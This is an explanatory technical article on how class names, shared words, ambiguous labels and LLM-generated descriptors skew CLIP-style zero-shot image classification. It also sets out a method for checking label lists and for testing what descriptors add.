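# Lexical Shortcuts in Vision-Language Classifiers: When Shared Words Stand In for Visual Evidence

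## How words enter an image classifier's decision

A vision-language classifier assigns an image to a class by comparing the image with text that names or describes each class. To sort photographs of animals, a user types in the animals' names, and the model converts those words into numbers that it compares with each photograph. An ordinary image classifier instead has a fixed list of numbered outputs and does not use the class names in its calculations, so replacing "goldfish" with "class 1" changes none of its predictions. Using names lets a user set up a new vision-language classifier in minutes, but it also means that an ambiguous name, or a word that two phrases share, can change a score even when the photograph is the same.

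The best-known model of this type is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which the company OpenAI released in 2021.

### Two encoders and one scoring rule

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a word or sentence into another list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images, each with a text that accompanied it on the internet. They used contrastive training, which compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the false ones.

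The classifier measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Normalising each embedding (dividing it by its length) simplifies the calculation, because the cosine similarity is then the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

This training does not tie words to regions of the picture. Radford and colleagues first tried a model that predicted the words of each caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which whole text goes with which image. If a caption mentions a shark and a cage, training moves the embedding of the whole photograph towards the embedding of the whole caption, whether or not the photograph shows either one.

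Zero-shot classification reuses the trained encoders without any labelled examples of the classes. Write $v$ for the normalised embedding of the image and $t_k$ for the normalised embedding of the name of class $k$. The predicted class is

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k} \; v \cdot t_k ,$$

the class whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the image embedding. With this rule CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and so matched an earlier network, the original ResNet-50, that had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

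The classifier's only information about class $k$ is $t_k$, which comes from text alone. If the words suggest an unintended meaning, no other term in the formula can correct it. For example, when the class "crane" refers to the bird, the text encoder has no way to exclude the machine.

### Adding descriptors and concepts

Captions are rarely single words, so users of CLIP put the class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from that template alone, and another 3.5 from using 80 templates at once. To combine several prompts, one averages their embeddings. If class $k$ has $J$ prompts with normalised embeddings $t_{k1}, \dots, t_{kJ}$, then, in the form that *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) gives,

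$$t_k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} t_{kj} ,$$

and this average takes the place of the single name in the scoring rule.

The templates differ in phrasing but add almost nothing about the class. To add visual detail, Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, a language model, which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. They put each answer, a short descriptor such as "a beak" for a hen or "stripes" for a tiger, into a prompt of the form "{class name}, which has {descriptor}". The score of a class is the mean similarity between the image and its descriptor prompts. On ImageNet, the method raised the accuracy of one CLIP model from 58.5% to 63.0%.

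Averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the embeddings, since a dot product distributes over a sum, unless the averaged embedding is then rescaled to length 1. Menon and Vondrick preferred to average scores because this shows which descriptors scored high for the winning class, and they therefore called the model explainable by construction. They kept the class name in every prompt because a descriptor's meaning can depend on the class, as a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". But a high score for "hen, which has a beak" may then mean that the photograph matches "beak" or merely that it matches "hen". *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives strong support to the second reading, since removing the class name from such prompts lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%.

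A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of concepts, which are human-readable properties or objects such as "feathers" or "a watch face", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in each training image. Many newer ones use CLIP to measure the similarity between the image and each concept phrase, and take this image-side score as the concept score.

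The model also needs to know how much each concept counts for each class. Most concept bottleneck models learn these weights from labelled images. Some take them from text, and for the present subject those are the interesting ones. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, set the weight of a concept for a class equal to the cosine similarity between the concept phrase and the class name, computed with a general text encoder. That is the class-side score, and no image enters into it. The total for image $x$ and class $k$ is a sum over concepts:

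$$\text{score}(x,k) = \sum_{j} \underbrace{a_j(x)}_{\text{image-side}} \times \underbrace{b_j(k)}_{\text{class-side}} .$$

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use a sum of the same form in EZPC, the method they present in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. The concept directions start as CLIP's embeddings of the concept phrases, and training adjusts them so that the sum reproduces CLIP's own zero-shot predictions. The explanation of a prediction is the list of products $a_j(x) \times b_j(k)$, sorted from largest to smallest.

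### What a lexical shortcut is

A lexical shortcut is a score or prediction that depends on a word association between texts when it is supposed to depend on a visible feature. Zero-shot classification relies on associations between words, so they are not errors in themselves. Sammani and colleagues point out that in a good text embedding, the neighbours of "goldfish" might include "freshwater", "fins" and "orange". If a classifier gives "fins" a large weight for goldfish, that weight reflects a real feature of goldfish. The error occurs when somebody reads the association as evidence that fins are visible in a particular photograph, or when the association depends on a meaning that does not apply to the class.

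Since the concept sum has two factors, a shortcut can get in through either.

A picture of a shark can score high on the phrase "a shark cage" even if it shows no cage, because the phrase contains "shark". Training places shark photographs near captions that mention sharks, and the phrase also lies near those captions, so the photograph and the phrase end up close together. CLIP's poor handling of how words combine probably contributes, since if it treats "a shark cage" as "shark" plus "cage", a shark alone matches half the phrase. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) confirms earlier findings that CLIP treats the concepts in a caption as an unordered collection when matching images with text. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, a caption with the colours swapped can score about as high as the correct one.

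When Ozdemir and colleagues averaged EZPC's concept activations over nine randomly chosen photographs of the ImageNet class "hammerhead", "a shark cage" ranked highest, ahead of "a shark" and "other sharks". This suggests that shared words can stand in for visual evidence, but it is well short of proof. Divers photograph sharks from cages, and a cage in some of the nine pictures would explain part of the ranking. The list includes "a sandpiper", which shares no word with sharks and also appears for the hognose snake, so some entries look like noise.

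There is a further reason for caution about any single phrase in these lists. After training, the average similarity between a concept direction in EZPC and the phrase it started from was 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as a sign that the meaning survives training. But in the same CLIP model two different concept phrases had an average similarity of 0.69 to each other, and next to that figure 0.65 is less reassuring. The printed phrase is a rough label for the direction. (The 0.69 also shows that a "high" similarity between two texts can only mean high compared with other pairs, because nearly all pairs are fairly similar.)

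The class name "tiger shark" scores high on a concept about tigers because the two texts share a word, regardless of what the photograph shows. Sammani and colleagues guard against this before computing any weights. They start with a list of 20,000 common English words and delete the class name, each word inside it ("tiger" and "shark" for "tiger shark"), its parent categories, its synonyms and other species of the same category. This precaution does not show how much the deleted words would have distorted the results.

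An example with invented numbers shows how the damage would arise. Suppose the concept "a tiger's whiskers" has an image-side score of 0.20 for an underwater photograph, a middling value that reflects nothing in particular. Suppose its class-side score is 0.80 for "tiger shark", because of the shared word, and 0.70 for "hammerhead". Multiplying the scores adds 0.16 to the tiger shark's total and 0.14 to the hammerhead's. The concept therefore favours the tiger shark by 0.02, although the photograph shows no whiskers, and it will favour the tiger shark in every photograph where its image-side score is positive. One such concept has little effect, but dozens of tiger phrases would have a larger one, and people would not notice the problem by looking at the pictures.

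Tiger sharks are named for their stripes, so the association with tigers correctly suggests "stripes", although it also wrongly suggests "whiskers". A rule that excluded every shared word would therefore remove some good evidence along with the bad.

The product alone is not enough to identify which factor made it large. A big contribution from "a shark fin" to the class "tiger shark" could come from a visible fin, from the word "shark" acting on the image side, from the same word acting on the class side, or from all three. A concept bottleneck model that learned its weights from labelled images does not compute a class-side score from text, so the shared word cannot act there. The word can still act on the image side wherever CLIP supplies the concept scores.

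### What a shortcut does to the result

The obvious harm is a wrong prediction. Menon and Vondrick searched for the images that best matched "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" and found two Chow Chows, a breed of dog, among the top ten. Golden fur is certainly part of the reason. They suspect the name is too, because the breed's Chinese name contains the word for lion and the breed did not appear for the other lion descriptors, but they did not test this. With labelled images, one can at least count such errors and see whether the count changes when the wording does.

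Accuracy figures don't reveal when a correct prediction has an unsupported explanation, so someone has to check the concepts against the image. When Menon and Vondrick searched with "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat", the top images did show jaguars, but stock photos of jaguars ranked above photographs of visibly stocky ones. A classifier that labels such a stock photo "jaguar" is correct, but its high score for "stocky" reflects the type of photo rather than the cat's build. EZPC gives a similar case without any shared word. Its ten leading concepts for an image of the class "sea" included a hammock and a paddleboard, and Ozdemir and colleagues note that neither is visible in the image and that both reflect associations with the class. They also call EZPC's explanations faithful by construction, which is true in the narrow sense that the hammock term is one of the numbers in the sum,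 whether or not the image shows a hammock.

The remaining harm is that a concept can get too much weight, even when the explanation is true. Suppose a model must tell "tiger shark" from "hammerhead" using weights that come from text. The photograph clearly shows a fin, so "a shark fin" deserves its image-side score. Both species have fins, so the concept should favour neither. But if the word "shark" gives the concept a larger class-side score for "tiger shark", a correctly recognised fin pushes the prediction towards that class. Checking whether the fin is there won't reveal the fault, and accuracy may look fine until the test set contains enough hammerheads. The fault can be found by comparing the weight with how well the concept separates the classes in labelled images.

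### Backgrounds and printed words

Image classifiers have other bad habits that look similar in a list of results and have different causes.

A classifier can also rely on a background or other incidental feature that really is in the image. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the image embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions and found that it treated a red hue as a sign that the lesion was not a melanoma. When they artificially changed the red colouring, accuracy dropped from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanoma images and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. This shortcut is dangerous, but it is not lexical, because the classifier received no text and the red was in the pixels. Whether the shark cage is a lexical shortcut depends on the photograph. If a cage is in view, a high score for "a shark cage" is accurate, and using it to recognise sharks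 is reliance on a background.

Words can also enter the decision as text printed in the image. CLIP can read such text to some extent because many of its training images contained it. Menon and Vondrick used CLIP to search for photographs of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, a month after the date they give for CLIP's training. Only one correct photograph reached the top ten, and in that one the ship's name was legible on the ship. The word that produced this match was in the picture and could be covered up, whereas a lexical shortcut relies on a word in the prompt, the class name or the concept list, which covering parts of the picture does not remove. The jaguar example has features of both, since stock photos scored highest when the word "stock" was printed on them but also scored high without it.

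The distinction matters in practice because different faults respond to different fixes. Dreyer and colleagues collected over 220 failure cases from several CLIP models and sorted them into ambiguous words, compound nouns, printed text and spurious visual correlations. Classifying with text prompts was more robust to the visual correlations than training a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, but considerably less robust to ambiguous wording and printed text. Putting the class name into a template such as "an image of…" reduced errors from printed text but helped less with words that have two meanings.

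## Checking class names for second meanings and misleading parts

Ambiguous and compound names are the easiest of these faults to look for, because a person can read the label list before testing any images. This mostly finds names that might cause errors, since a name with two meanings may still work well. Errors are certain only when different things have identical names.

A reader can go through the list in four steps:

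1. Write out the exact text that the encoder will receive for each class, and search for strings that are the same or nearly the same.
2. Look up each name in a dictionary that separates senses, and write down which sense the dataset intends.
3. Split each compound name into its words, and mark any word that names something the picture will not show.
4. Mark names that people seldom write in captions, such as scientific names and trade terms.

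ImageNet is a good list to practise on because many people use it and it has examples of every problem. Each of its 1,000 classes corresponds to one meaning in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words into sets of synonyms called synsets. Each synset has its own code, which identifies a single meaning even when the words in the set have several.

### Two classes named "crane"

The word "crane" names two ImageNet classes, a wading bird (class 134) and a construction machine (class 517). Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, which lists all 1,000 class names, calls the machine "crane_1", but that suffix was added later. According to a user in the Hugging Face discussion *Label for id 517 do not match with original imagenet-1k dataset*, the original list has plain "crane" for both. Radford and colleagues had already cited the two cranes in the CLIP paper as a case where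 the text encoder lacks the context to tell the senses apart.

If two classes have the same text, the text encoder computes the same embedding for both. So $t_{134} = t_{517}$, and for every image embedding $v$

$$v \cdot t_{134} - v \cdot t_{517} = v \cdot (t_{134} - t_{517}) = 0 .$$

When two classes share a name, they get the same score whatever the photograph shows. A better image encoder would not change this, and neither would averaging over 80 templates, because each template produces the same sentence for both classes and the two averages are equal.

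The software still has to return one class. Common implementations return the first tied entry, here the bird, so they never return the machine. Breaking ties at random would assign each class about half of the photographs for which "crane" scores highest. With equal numbers of bird and machine photographs, the expected average accuracy over the two classes is at most 50% under either rule.

*Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak, 2023) reports CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's two "crane" classes, the bird and the machine. When both classes had the same description, accuracy was 46% on the bird and 0% on the machine. One would expect this if every tie went to the bird, which has the lower class number, though the paper does not discuss ties. ImageNet has 50 test photographs per class, so CLIP labelled 23 birds correctly and assigned the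 other 27 to classes with different names, errors that a tie between the two crane classes cannot explain. Giving each sense its own descriptions raised accuracy to 78% for the bird and 76% for the machine. Those descriptions also added visual detail, which may explain some of the bird's gain.

Duplicate class names also limit the model's confidence. A softmax function can turn CLIP's scores into probabilities by making them positive and making them add up to 1. The two "crane" classes have equal scores, so they get equal probabilities, and neither can exceed 0.5, however clear the picture. A program that discards predictions below 0.6 would therefore discard every "crane" prediction.

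Duplicate class names can cause errors even with an ordinary classifier, which never uses the names in its calculations. The users in the Hugging Face discussion found that models on the site came with a table for converting names into class numbers. Such a table can hold "crane" only once, and it mapped the name to 517, the class for the machine, so anyone looking up the bird got the wrong number. One participant recommended using the synset codes as labels and keeping the English names only as descriptions, and added that name conflicts are much worse in the larger ImageNet-22k. This is good advice for labeling classes, but a vision-language classifier still needs a distinct name for each class.

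### Duplicates that a simple search misses

Many ImageNet classes have more than one name. If the encoder always receives the first, classes 638 and 639 are both "maillot". Class 264 is "Cardigan", a breed of corgi, and class 474 is "cardigan", the garment. A case-sensitive search for duplicates would miss this second pair, but Radford and colleagues describe a text encoder that converts everything to lower case. CLIP therefore receives identical names for the dog and the garment, as it does for the cranes. The search should run on the text in the form the model uses.

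A person needs to check near-duplicate names. Class 836 is "sunglass" and class 837 is "sunglasses", and someone tidying the list can easily change the first into the second. A GitHub user proposed a correction for this mistake in a list that already distinguished "crane bird" from "construction crane" but still used "sunglasses" for both classes.

Giving the encoder every synonym does not solve the problem, because some classes also share synonyms. "Missile" is the whole name of class 657 and the second name of class 744, "projectile, missile". "Panther" appears under both cougar and jaguar, and "polecat" appears under both the skunk and a relative of the ferret. Averaging the embeddings of all of a class's synonyms would therefore mix a little of one class into another.

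The reader should also ask whether the two classes differ at all. The two "crane" classes, a bird and a machine, are different things that share a name, so new wording can separate them. "Missile" and "projectile, missile" may be nearly the same thing listed twice. If so, better names would help little, and merging the classes might be more honest.

### Names with more than one sense

A name can be unique in its list and still be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer" in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset. Anyone who sees the whole list knows that this boxer is a dog, but the text encoder processes each name on its own, and the word could just as well mean an athlete. (They supplied the missing context by ending the prompt with "a type of pet".)

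How much harm a second meaning does depends on the other classes. A list of pet breeds has no class for athletes, so the classifier can still label a boxer dog correctly even if the embedding for "boxer" leans towards the sport. "Boxer" only needs to score higher than the other breeds, and the likely error is labelling some boxer dogs as a breed with a clearer name. If the classifier also has to sort pictures of people, it may label athletes as "boxer" too.

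Many ImageNet class names have second meanings, but people reading the list hardly notice because the neighbouring entries make the intended meaning clear. "Kite" comes just before the bald eagle, "drake" comes between the toucan and a species of merganser, and "admiral" and "monarch" are among the butterflies. It helps to shuffle the list and read each name on its own, which is closer to how the encoder receives it.

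A sense dictionary makes the check more systematic. The entry for "crane" in ConceptNet, a database of relations between words, lists a wading bird, a lifting device, and a verb meaning to stretch. The reader then writes the intended sense next to the class name, with its WordNet code if it has one.

Automatically giving each class name its most common WordNet sense is not safe. Ogezi and colleagues tried this for datasets without WordNet codes and had to correct 18 names by hand in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. For instance, the method assigned "ray" the sense of a beam of light, but the class was the sea creature. It made no errors on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have only ten classes each. The 18 corrections count names whose most common WordNet sense was wrong, not names that CLIP misreads, because a different sense may dominate CLIP's training captions.

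The number of senses a class name has doesn't indicate how bad the name is. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) tested CLIP on more than 48,000 pairs of images and sentences. Each sentence had a matching image and a near miss in which the subject, verb or object was different. The more WordNet senses the shared words had, the further the matching image scored above the near miss, although the researchers had expected ambiguous words to cause trouble. The gap widened because the near miss's score fell while the matching image's score stayed about the same.

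This is surprising, and it is evidence against any rule that ranks names by their number of dictionary senses. It is weaker evidence against the worry about "crane", because Castro and colleagues tested words inside sentences, where a subject, a verb and an object help clarify one another's meaning. A class name usually lacks that context. So a second sense is only a reason to mark a name for testing.

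### Why a short name fixes its sense poorly

CLIP's text encoder splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. It replaces each token with the same starting numbers regardless of which meaning is intended, so the bird and the machine that share a name start out identical. The network then adjusts each token's numbers based on the tokens before it, and the result at the end-of-text marker becomes the embedding.

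The word "construction" in "a construction crane" can push the result towards the machine. The template "A photo of a crane." makes the text look more like a caption, but its other words suit either the bird or the machine.

When the context doesn't show which meaning of a class name is intended, the model's interpretation depends on the captions it saw in training. Radford and colleagues collected their data by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and they took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The cap keeps common words from dominating the data, but it doesn't balance the different meanings of a word. If most captions with the word "crane" describe machines, most of the pairs collected for it will too.

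Some invented numbers show how this could lose birds. Let $m$ be the typical direction of photographs of machines and $b$ that of photographs of the birds, and suppose that training leaves the word at a mixture weighted by its captions, with 80% of them about machines:

$$t_{\text{crane}} = 0.8\,m + 0.2\,b .$$

A photograph of the bird has a similarity of 0.30 to $b$ and 0.10 to $m$, so its score for "crane" is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.14$. If the same photograph scores 0.20 for "little blue heron", which has only one meaning, the classifier chooses the heron. A photograph of a machine, with the two similarities reversed, scores 0.26 for "crane" and is classified correctly. Real embeddings may not mix this neatly, but a similar effect would account for the 27 cranes that were assigned to other classes in the experiment by Ogezi and colleagues.

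Short texts also did badly in the study by Castro and colleagues, where the gap between right and wrong images was small for captions of about three words and grew with length. That fits the explanation from context, but it would also fit a simpler one, that a short caption gives the model less information of any kind to match.

### Compounds whose parts name something else

Some class names, such as "guinea pig" and "sea lion", contain the name of a different animal. If CLIP treated such a name as separate words, it would score images by how well they matched each word. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) tests how far it does this, using a benchmark of 400 common English compounds. Each compound has three images, one showing the compound and the other two each showing one of its nouns. Given the text "A photo of a" followed by the compound,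 the model succeeds if the image of the compound scores above both of the others.

| Model or group | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| People | 96.25% |
| OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP | 83.90% |
| CLIP | 78.25% |
| CLIP with the two nouns in reverse order | 41.00% |
| Random choice | 33.33% |

CLIP got 87 of the 400 wrong, while people got 15 wrong. But CLIP is clearly not adding up two separate words, because its accuracy falls almost to chance when the same nouns are reversed. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP has some understanding of how the nouns relate. It could also mean that CLIP has learned many compounds as fixed phrases, which become nonsense when reversed. This is plausible because the search list OpenAI used to collect the training data included frequent word pairs and the titles of Wikipedia articles.

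Kumar and colleagues then sorted the compounds by what the picture shows. In 199 of them, one noun is visible and the other only modifies it, as in "coffee grain". In 106, both are visible, as in "snow ball", and in the remaining 95, neither is, as in "cricket bat". CLIP made the most mistakes on compounds like "coffee grain" and the fewest on those like "cricket bat". They conclude that CLIP has a limited grasp of nouns used as attributes. But they compare numbers of mistakes, and the "coffee grain" group is about twice the size of each of the others, so it would have the most mistakes even if all three were equally hard. The low count for compounds like "cricket bat" is more interesting, since one might expect compounds that resemble neither of their parts to be the most misleading.

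The three-way choice is also fairly easy. Kumar and colleagues left out compounds such as "cheesecake", which is hard to tell from other cakes in a picture. When they made CLIP choose among all the images in the benchmark, its accuracy dropped to 12%. That is still far above chance, and many of the errors may have nothing to do with the parts of the compound, but the drop suggests that 78.25% overstates the model's ability.

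A classifier also faces a different task. The benchmark fixes one text and compares images, while a classifier fixes one image and compares texts. A photograph of a lion may score quite high for "sea lion" and still be classified correctly, because "lion" is class 291 in ImageNet and probably scores higher. Take "lion" off the list and that protection is gone. The reader should therefore check two things about every misleading part:

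- If the part is also a class, as "lion" is, photographs of the compound may drift to that class.
- If the part is not a class but may turn up in the pictures, its photographs may drift to the compound.

### Words that attach to the wrong object

Some names contain an accurate word that can still match the wrong thing. ImageNet separates the white stork from the black stork and the red fox from the grey fox by colour, and CLIP is poor at linking a colour to the object that has it. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP a picture of a lemon and an eggplant and compared sentences about the lemon that differed only in the colour word. The best match was "purple". For the eggplant, it was "yellow".

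They repeated this with 494 pictures, each showing two different fruits or vegetables side by side in their natural colours, and gave CLIP five colours to choose from. CLIP chose the right colour for 1.1% of the pictures and the other object's colour for 93.2%. It was right 92.9% of the time when the picture showed a single object, so it could recognise the colours.

Guessing would have done far better than 1.1%, so the error must be systematic. Yamada and colleagues call it concept association bias. In their explanation, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and, by association, its yellow colour, so adding "yellow" contributes little. Adding "purple" accounts for some of the eggplant, which the sentence would otherwise leave out, so the sentence matches the whole picture better even though it is false. If this is right, breaking the link between object and colour should remove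 the effect, and it did. With objects in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon, CLIP chose the correct colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7%.

A grey fox in front of a red barn might score higher for "red fox" than it should. This is a prediction, because Yamada and colleagues did not test class names of this kind. A search for shared words would not find the problem, since "purple" and "eggplant" have no word in common. The reader can only mark the names that depend on a colour or a visible part, and later check pictures in which something else has that colour or part.

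The bias varies a good deal with how a model was trained. Yamada and colleagues compute a score from 0 to 1,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{correct}} + 1}{2},$$

where $A_{\text{other}}$ is the share of answers naming the other object's colour and $A_{\text{correct}}$ the share that are right. CLIP scored 0.961, and a model named OFA, which learned only by generating text, scored 0.111. The two differ in many other ways, so a fairer comparison is within BLIP, which has several outputs. Its CLIP-like output scored 0.896 and its caption-writing output 0.516.

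The measurements on compounds and colours come from models released between 2021 and 2023, so they do not show how a newer encoder such as Google's SigLIP 2 handles the same names. Dreyer and colleagues still found faults from ambiguous and compound names in larger versions of CLIP, so scale alone did not fix the problem there. A multimodal language model that receives the picture and the whole label list together might work out from the other breeds that "boxer" is a dog. But if two entries in the list both read "crane", the answer "crane" still does not identify the class.

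### Rare and technical names

A name can also fail because it appeared rarely in the encoder's training data. In *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) studied this using three collections of historical photographs, whose subject terms come from a thesaurus for art and architecture. For each term, they measured how similar its photographs are to one another and how close the term's embedding is to the average embedding of those photographs. The two measures were almost unrelated, so a class can look very distinctive and still have a name that CLIP cannot connect with it.

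Terms whose photographs were tightly grouped but far from the name gave poor search results in all three collections. In two of them, these terms did even worse than terms with a distant name and scattered photographs, possibly because a distant name misses every member of a tight group, while a scattered class has a few members close to the name by chance. Names of materials were a typical case, as their photographs clustered tightly but their labels were the worst placed. Technical names are therefore worth marking even when the object itself would be easy to recognise.

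Looking up a name in a thesaurus can introduce new ambiguity. Sebastian and colleagues used a program to match one collection's German keywords to thesaurus terms. They checked 50 of the matches by hand and found three errors, two of them caused by ambiguous words. "Schiff", for example, matched both a ship and the nave of a church.

The finished reading can be a short table that gives the intended meaning and the reason for suspicion. These entries are all from ImageNet:

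| Class name | What the class shows | Why it needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| hip | The fruit of a rose | The body part is a more familiar sense |
| walking stick | An insect | The whole phrase also names an object |
| Madagascar cat | A ring-tailed lemur | Several other classes are cats |
| hen-of-the-woods | A fungus | "Hen" is class 8 |
| Dutch oven | A cooking pot | The picture need not show an oven |
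| dowitcher | A wading bird | Few captions are likely to use the word |

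## Testing what descriptions add without the class name

Clear class names do not show what the descriptors contribute. The class-name confound occurs when descriptors seem informative only because the class name is in the same prompt, as when "hen" appears beside "a beak". Detecting it requires changing the name and the descriptor separately.

### Where the descriptors come from

Menon and Vondrick sent GPT-3 a question of the form "What are useful features for distinguishing a hen in a photo?" They began the answer and ended it with a hyphen so that GPT-3 would continue with a list. They then put each item into a prompt such as "hen, which has a beak".

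GPT-3 received the class name but no images, so it could describe the wrong meaning of a name. The ImageNet class "Vespa" is a make of scooter, but GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. Changing the name to "Vespa scooter" fixed this. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3's descriptors for a dataset of aircraft, including "dark clouds" for the fighter plane "Tornado" and "a mode dial" for the A300 airliner, as if it were a camera.

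Menon and Vondrick claim that you can tell from the scores that the model labelled an image a tiger because of its stripes rather than its tail. For that to be true, "tiger, which has stripes" would have to score higher when the stripes are visible than when grass hides them. Their main evidence is that accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3 to 5 points for four sizes of CLIP. But anything that improved the class embeddings would produce this gain, whether or not CLIP responded to stripes.

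### Four kinds of prompt

A full test needs four sets of prompts:

- the name with a real descriptor: "hen, which has a beak"
- the name with random text: "hen, which has foot loud"
- the descriptor alone: "a beak"
- the random text alone: "foot loud"

Each set should have about the same number of prompts per class, because averaging over more prompts can raise accuracy by itself. The baseline is the plain class name in the same template.

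Roth and colleagues supplied the second set with WaffleCLIP. It replaces the descriptors with random words or strings of characters, about as long as the dataset's class names, and uses 30 such prompts per class. Gare and colleagues supplied the third by cutting the class name out of Menon and Vondrick's prompts. Both groups used the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. For the last set, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) provide a near equivalent in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, where they gave each class descriptions drawn at random from the lists for all classes. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, but the difference hardly matters because text unrelated to the class should do no better than guessing on any version.

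| ImageNet accuracy | Real descriptors | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| Class name in the prompt | 59.7% | 60.1% |
| Class name left out | 15.5% | 0.1% |

Real descriptors do half a point worse than random text when the prompt includes the class name, but 15 points better when it doesn't. So the descriptors carry information about the classes, but the top row shows no sign that CLIP benefits from that information when it also has the name.

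Roth and colleagues got 58.2% with the plain name in the template "A photo of a…", and the real descriptors added 1.5 points. Gare and colleagues report a much larger gain, from 55.3% to 59.5%, but their baseline was the bare name without a template. A missing template probably also inflated the original result, in which Menon and Vondrick measured a gain of 4.5 points on ViT-B/32. Roth and colleagues gave that baseline the usual template and found a gain of 1.1 points, so a fair test has to hold the template constant.

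Two other studies also found that CLIP depends heavily on the class name. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that removing class names lowered scores by up to 40.5 points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) reports a significant drop on six datasets of closely related classes.

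### Why random text can help

It seems odd that "foot loud" should help anyone recognise a hen. A simplified model of the embeddings shows how it could. Suppose the embedding of a prompt with class name $k$ and description $d$ is a sum of three parts,

$$t_{k,d} = n_k + u_d + e_{k,d} ,$$

where $n_k$ comes from the name, $u_d$ comes from the description whatever the name, and $e_{k,d}$ is an accident of that particular wording. With a list $D_k$ of $J$ descriptions, the average score for an image embedding $v$ is

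$$\text{score}(k) = v \cdot n_k + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{d \in D_k} v \cdot u_d + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{d \in D_k} v \cdot e_{k,d} .$$

The middle term is the visual evidence that Menon and Vondrick hoped to use. If every class has the same random list, this term is the same for all of them and can't change the ranking. The last term still shrinks, because averaging over many prompts partly cancels the chance effects of wording. Random text can therefore improve the estimate of the name's meaning without describing anything.

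The model also predicts that random descriptions should do harm if each class gets different ones, because the middle term then favours some classes for no reason. Longer lists should reduce the harm. Roth and colleagues ran these variants on ImageNet with ViT-B/32:

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| The class's own GPT-3 descriptors | 63.1% |
| Random words and characters | 63.3% |
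| GPT-3 descriptors drawn at random, the same for every class | 62.9% |
| GPT-3 descriptors drawn at random for each class | 61.4% |
| The same, with five times as many | 62.8% |
| The whole descriptor list of another class | 59.6% |

Both predictions hold. The last row shows that CLIP doesn't ignore the descriptors. Giving each class another class's list lowered the score by 3.5 points, although the correct name was still in every prompt. Wrong descriptions can evidently do harm, even if correct ones bring little benefit.

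Some of that damage may come from shared words, though. Roth and colleagues mention that the lists often contain keywords specific to a class, such as "a Honda logo" for a Honda in their dataset of cars. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, swapping the lists left accuracy unchanged at 52.5%, apparently because CLIP could not use GPT-3's descriptions of birds well enough for the wrong ones to matter. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar result on ImageNetV2, where removing or changing the adjectives in Menon and Vondrick's descriptors made no significant difference to accuracy.

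Averages over datasets also hide differences between real descriptors and random text. On ViT-B/32, both averaged about 58.6% over eight datasets, but the real descriptors changed more of CLIP's predictions, for better and for worse. They beat random text by 1.3 points on aircraft, even with dark clouds and mode dials among the descriptors, and lost to it by 2.3 on flowers. With the larger ViT-L/14, combining the two kinds raised the average to 69.5%, against 69.1% for real descriptors and 69.0% for random text. The descriptor lists therefore probably contain some useful content, though the gain over real descriptors alone was only 0.4 points.

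### What 15.5% does and does not show

Accuracy collapses without the class name, and Gare and colleagues conclude that the descriptors "supply little visual evidence" and that CLIP relies on the name instead. The size of the drop justifies part of this conclusion. If CLIP recognised hens by checking for beaks and feathers, removing the word "hen" should not have cut its accuracy by three quarters.

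But 15.5% is about 155 times chance. ImageNet has dozens of birds, and "a beak" fits nearly all of them, so even a perfect beak detector could not pick out the hen. It might still be useful alongside the class name, which already narrows the choice.

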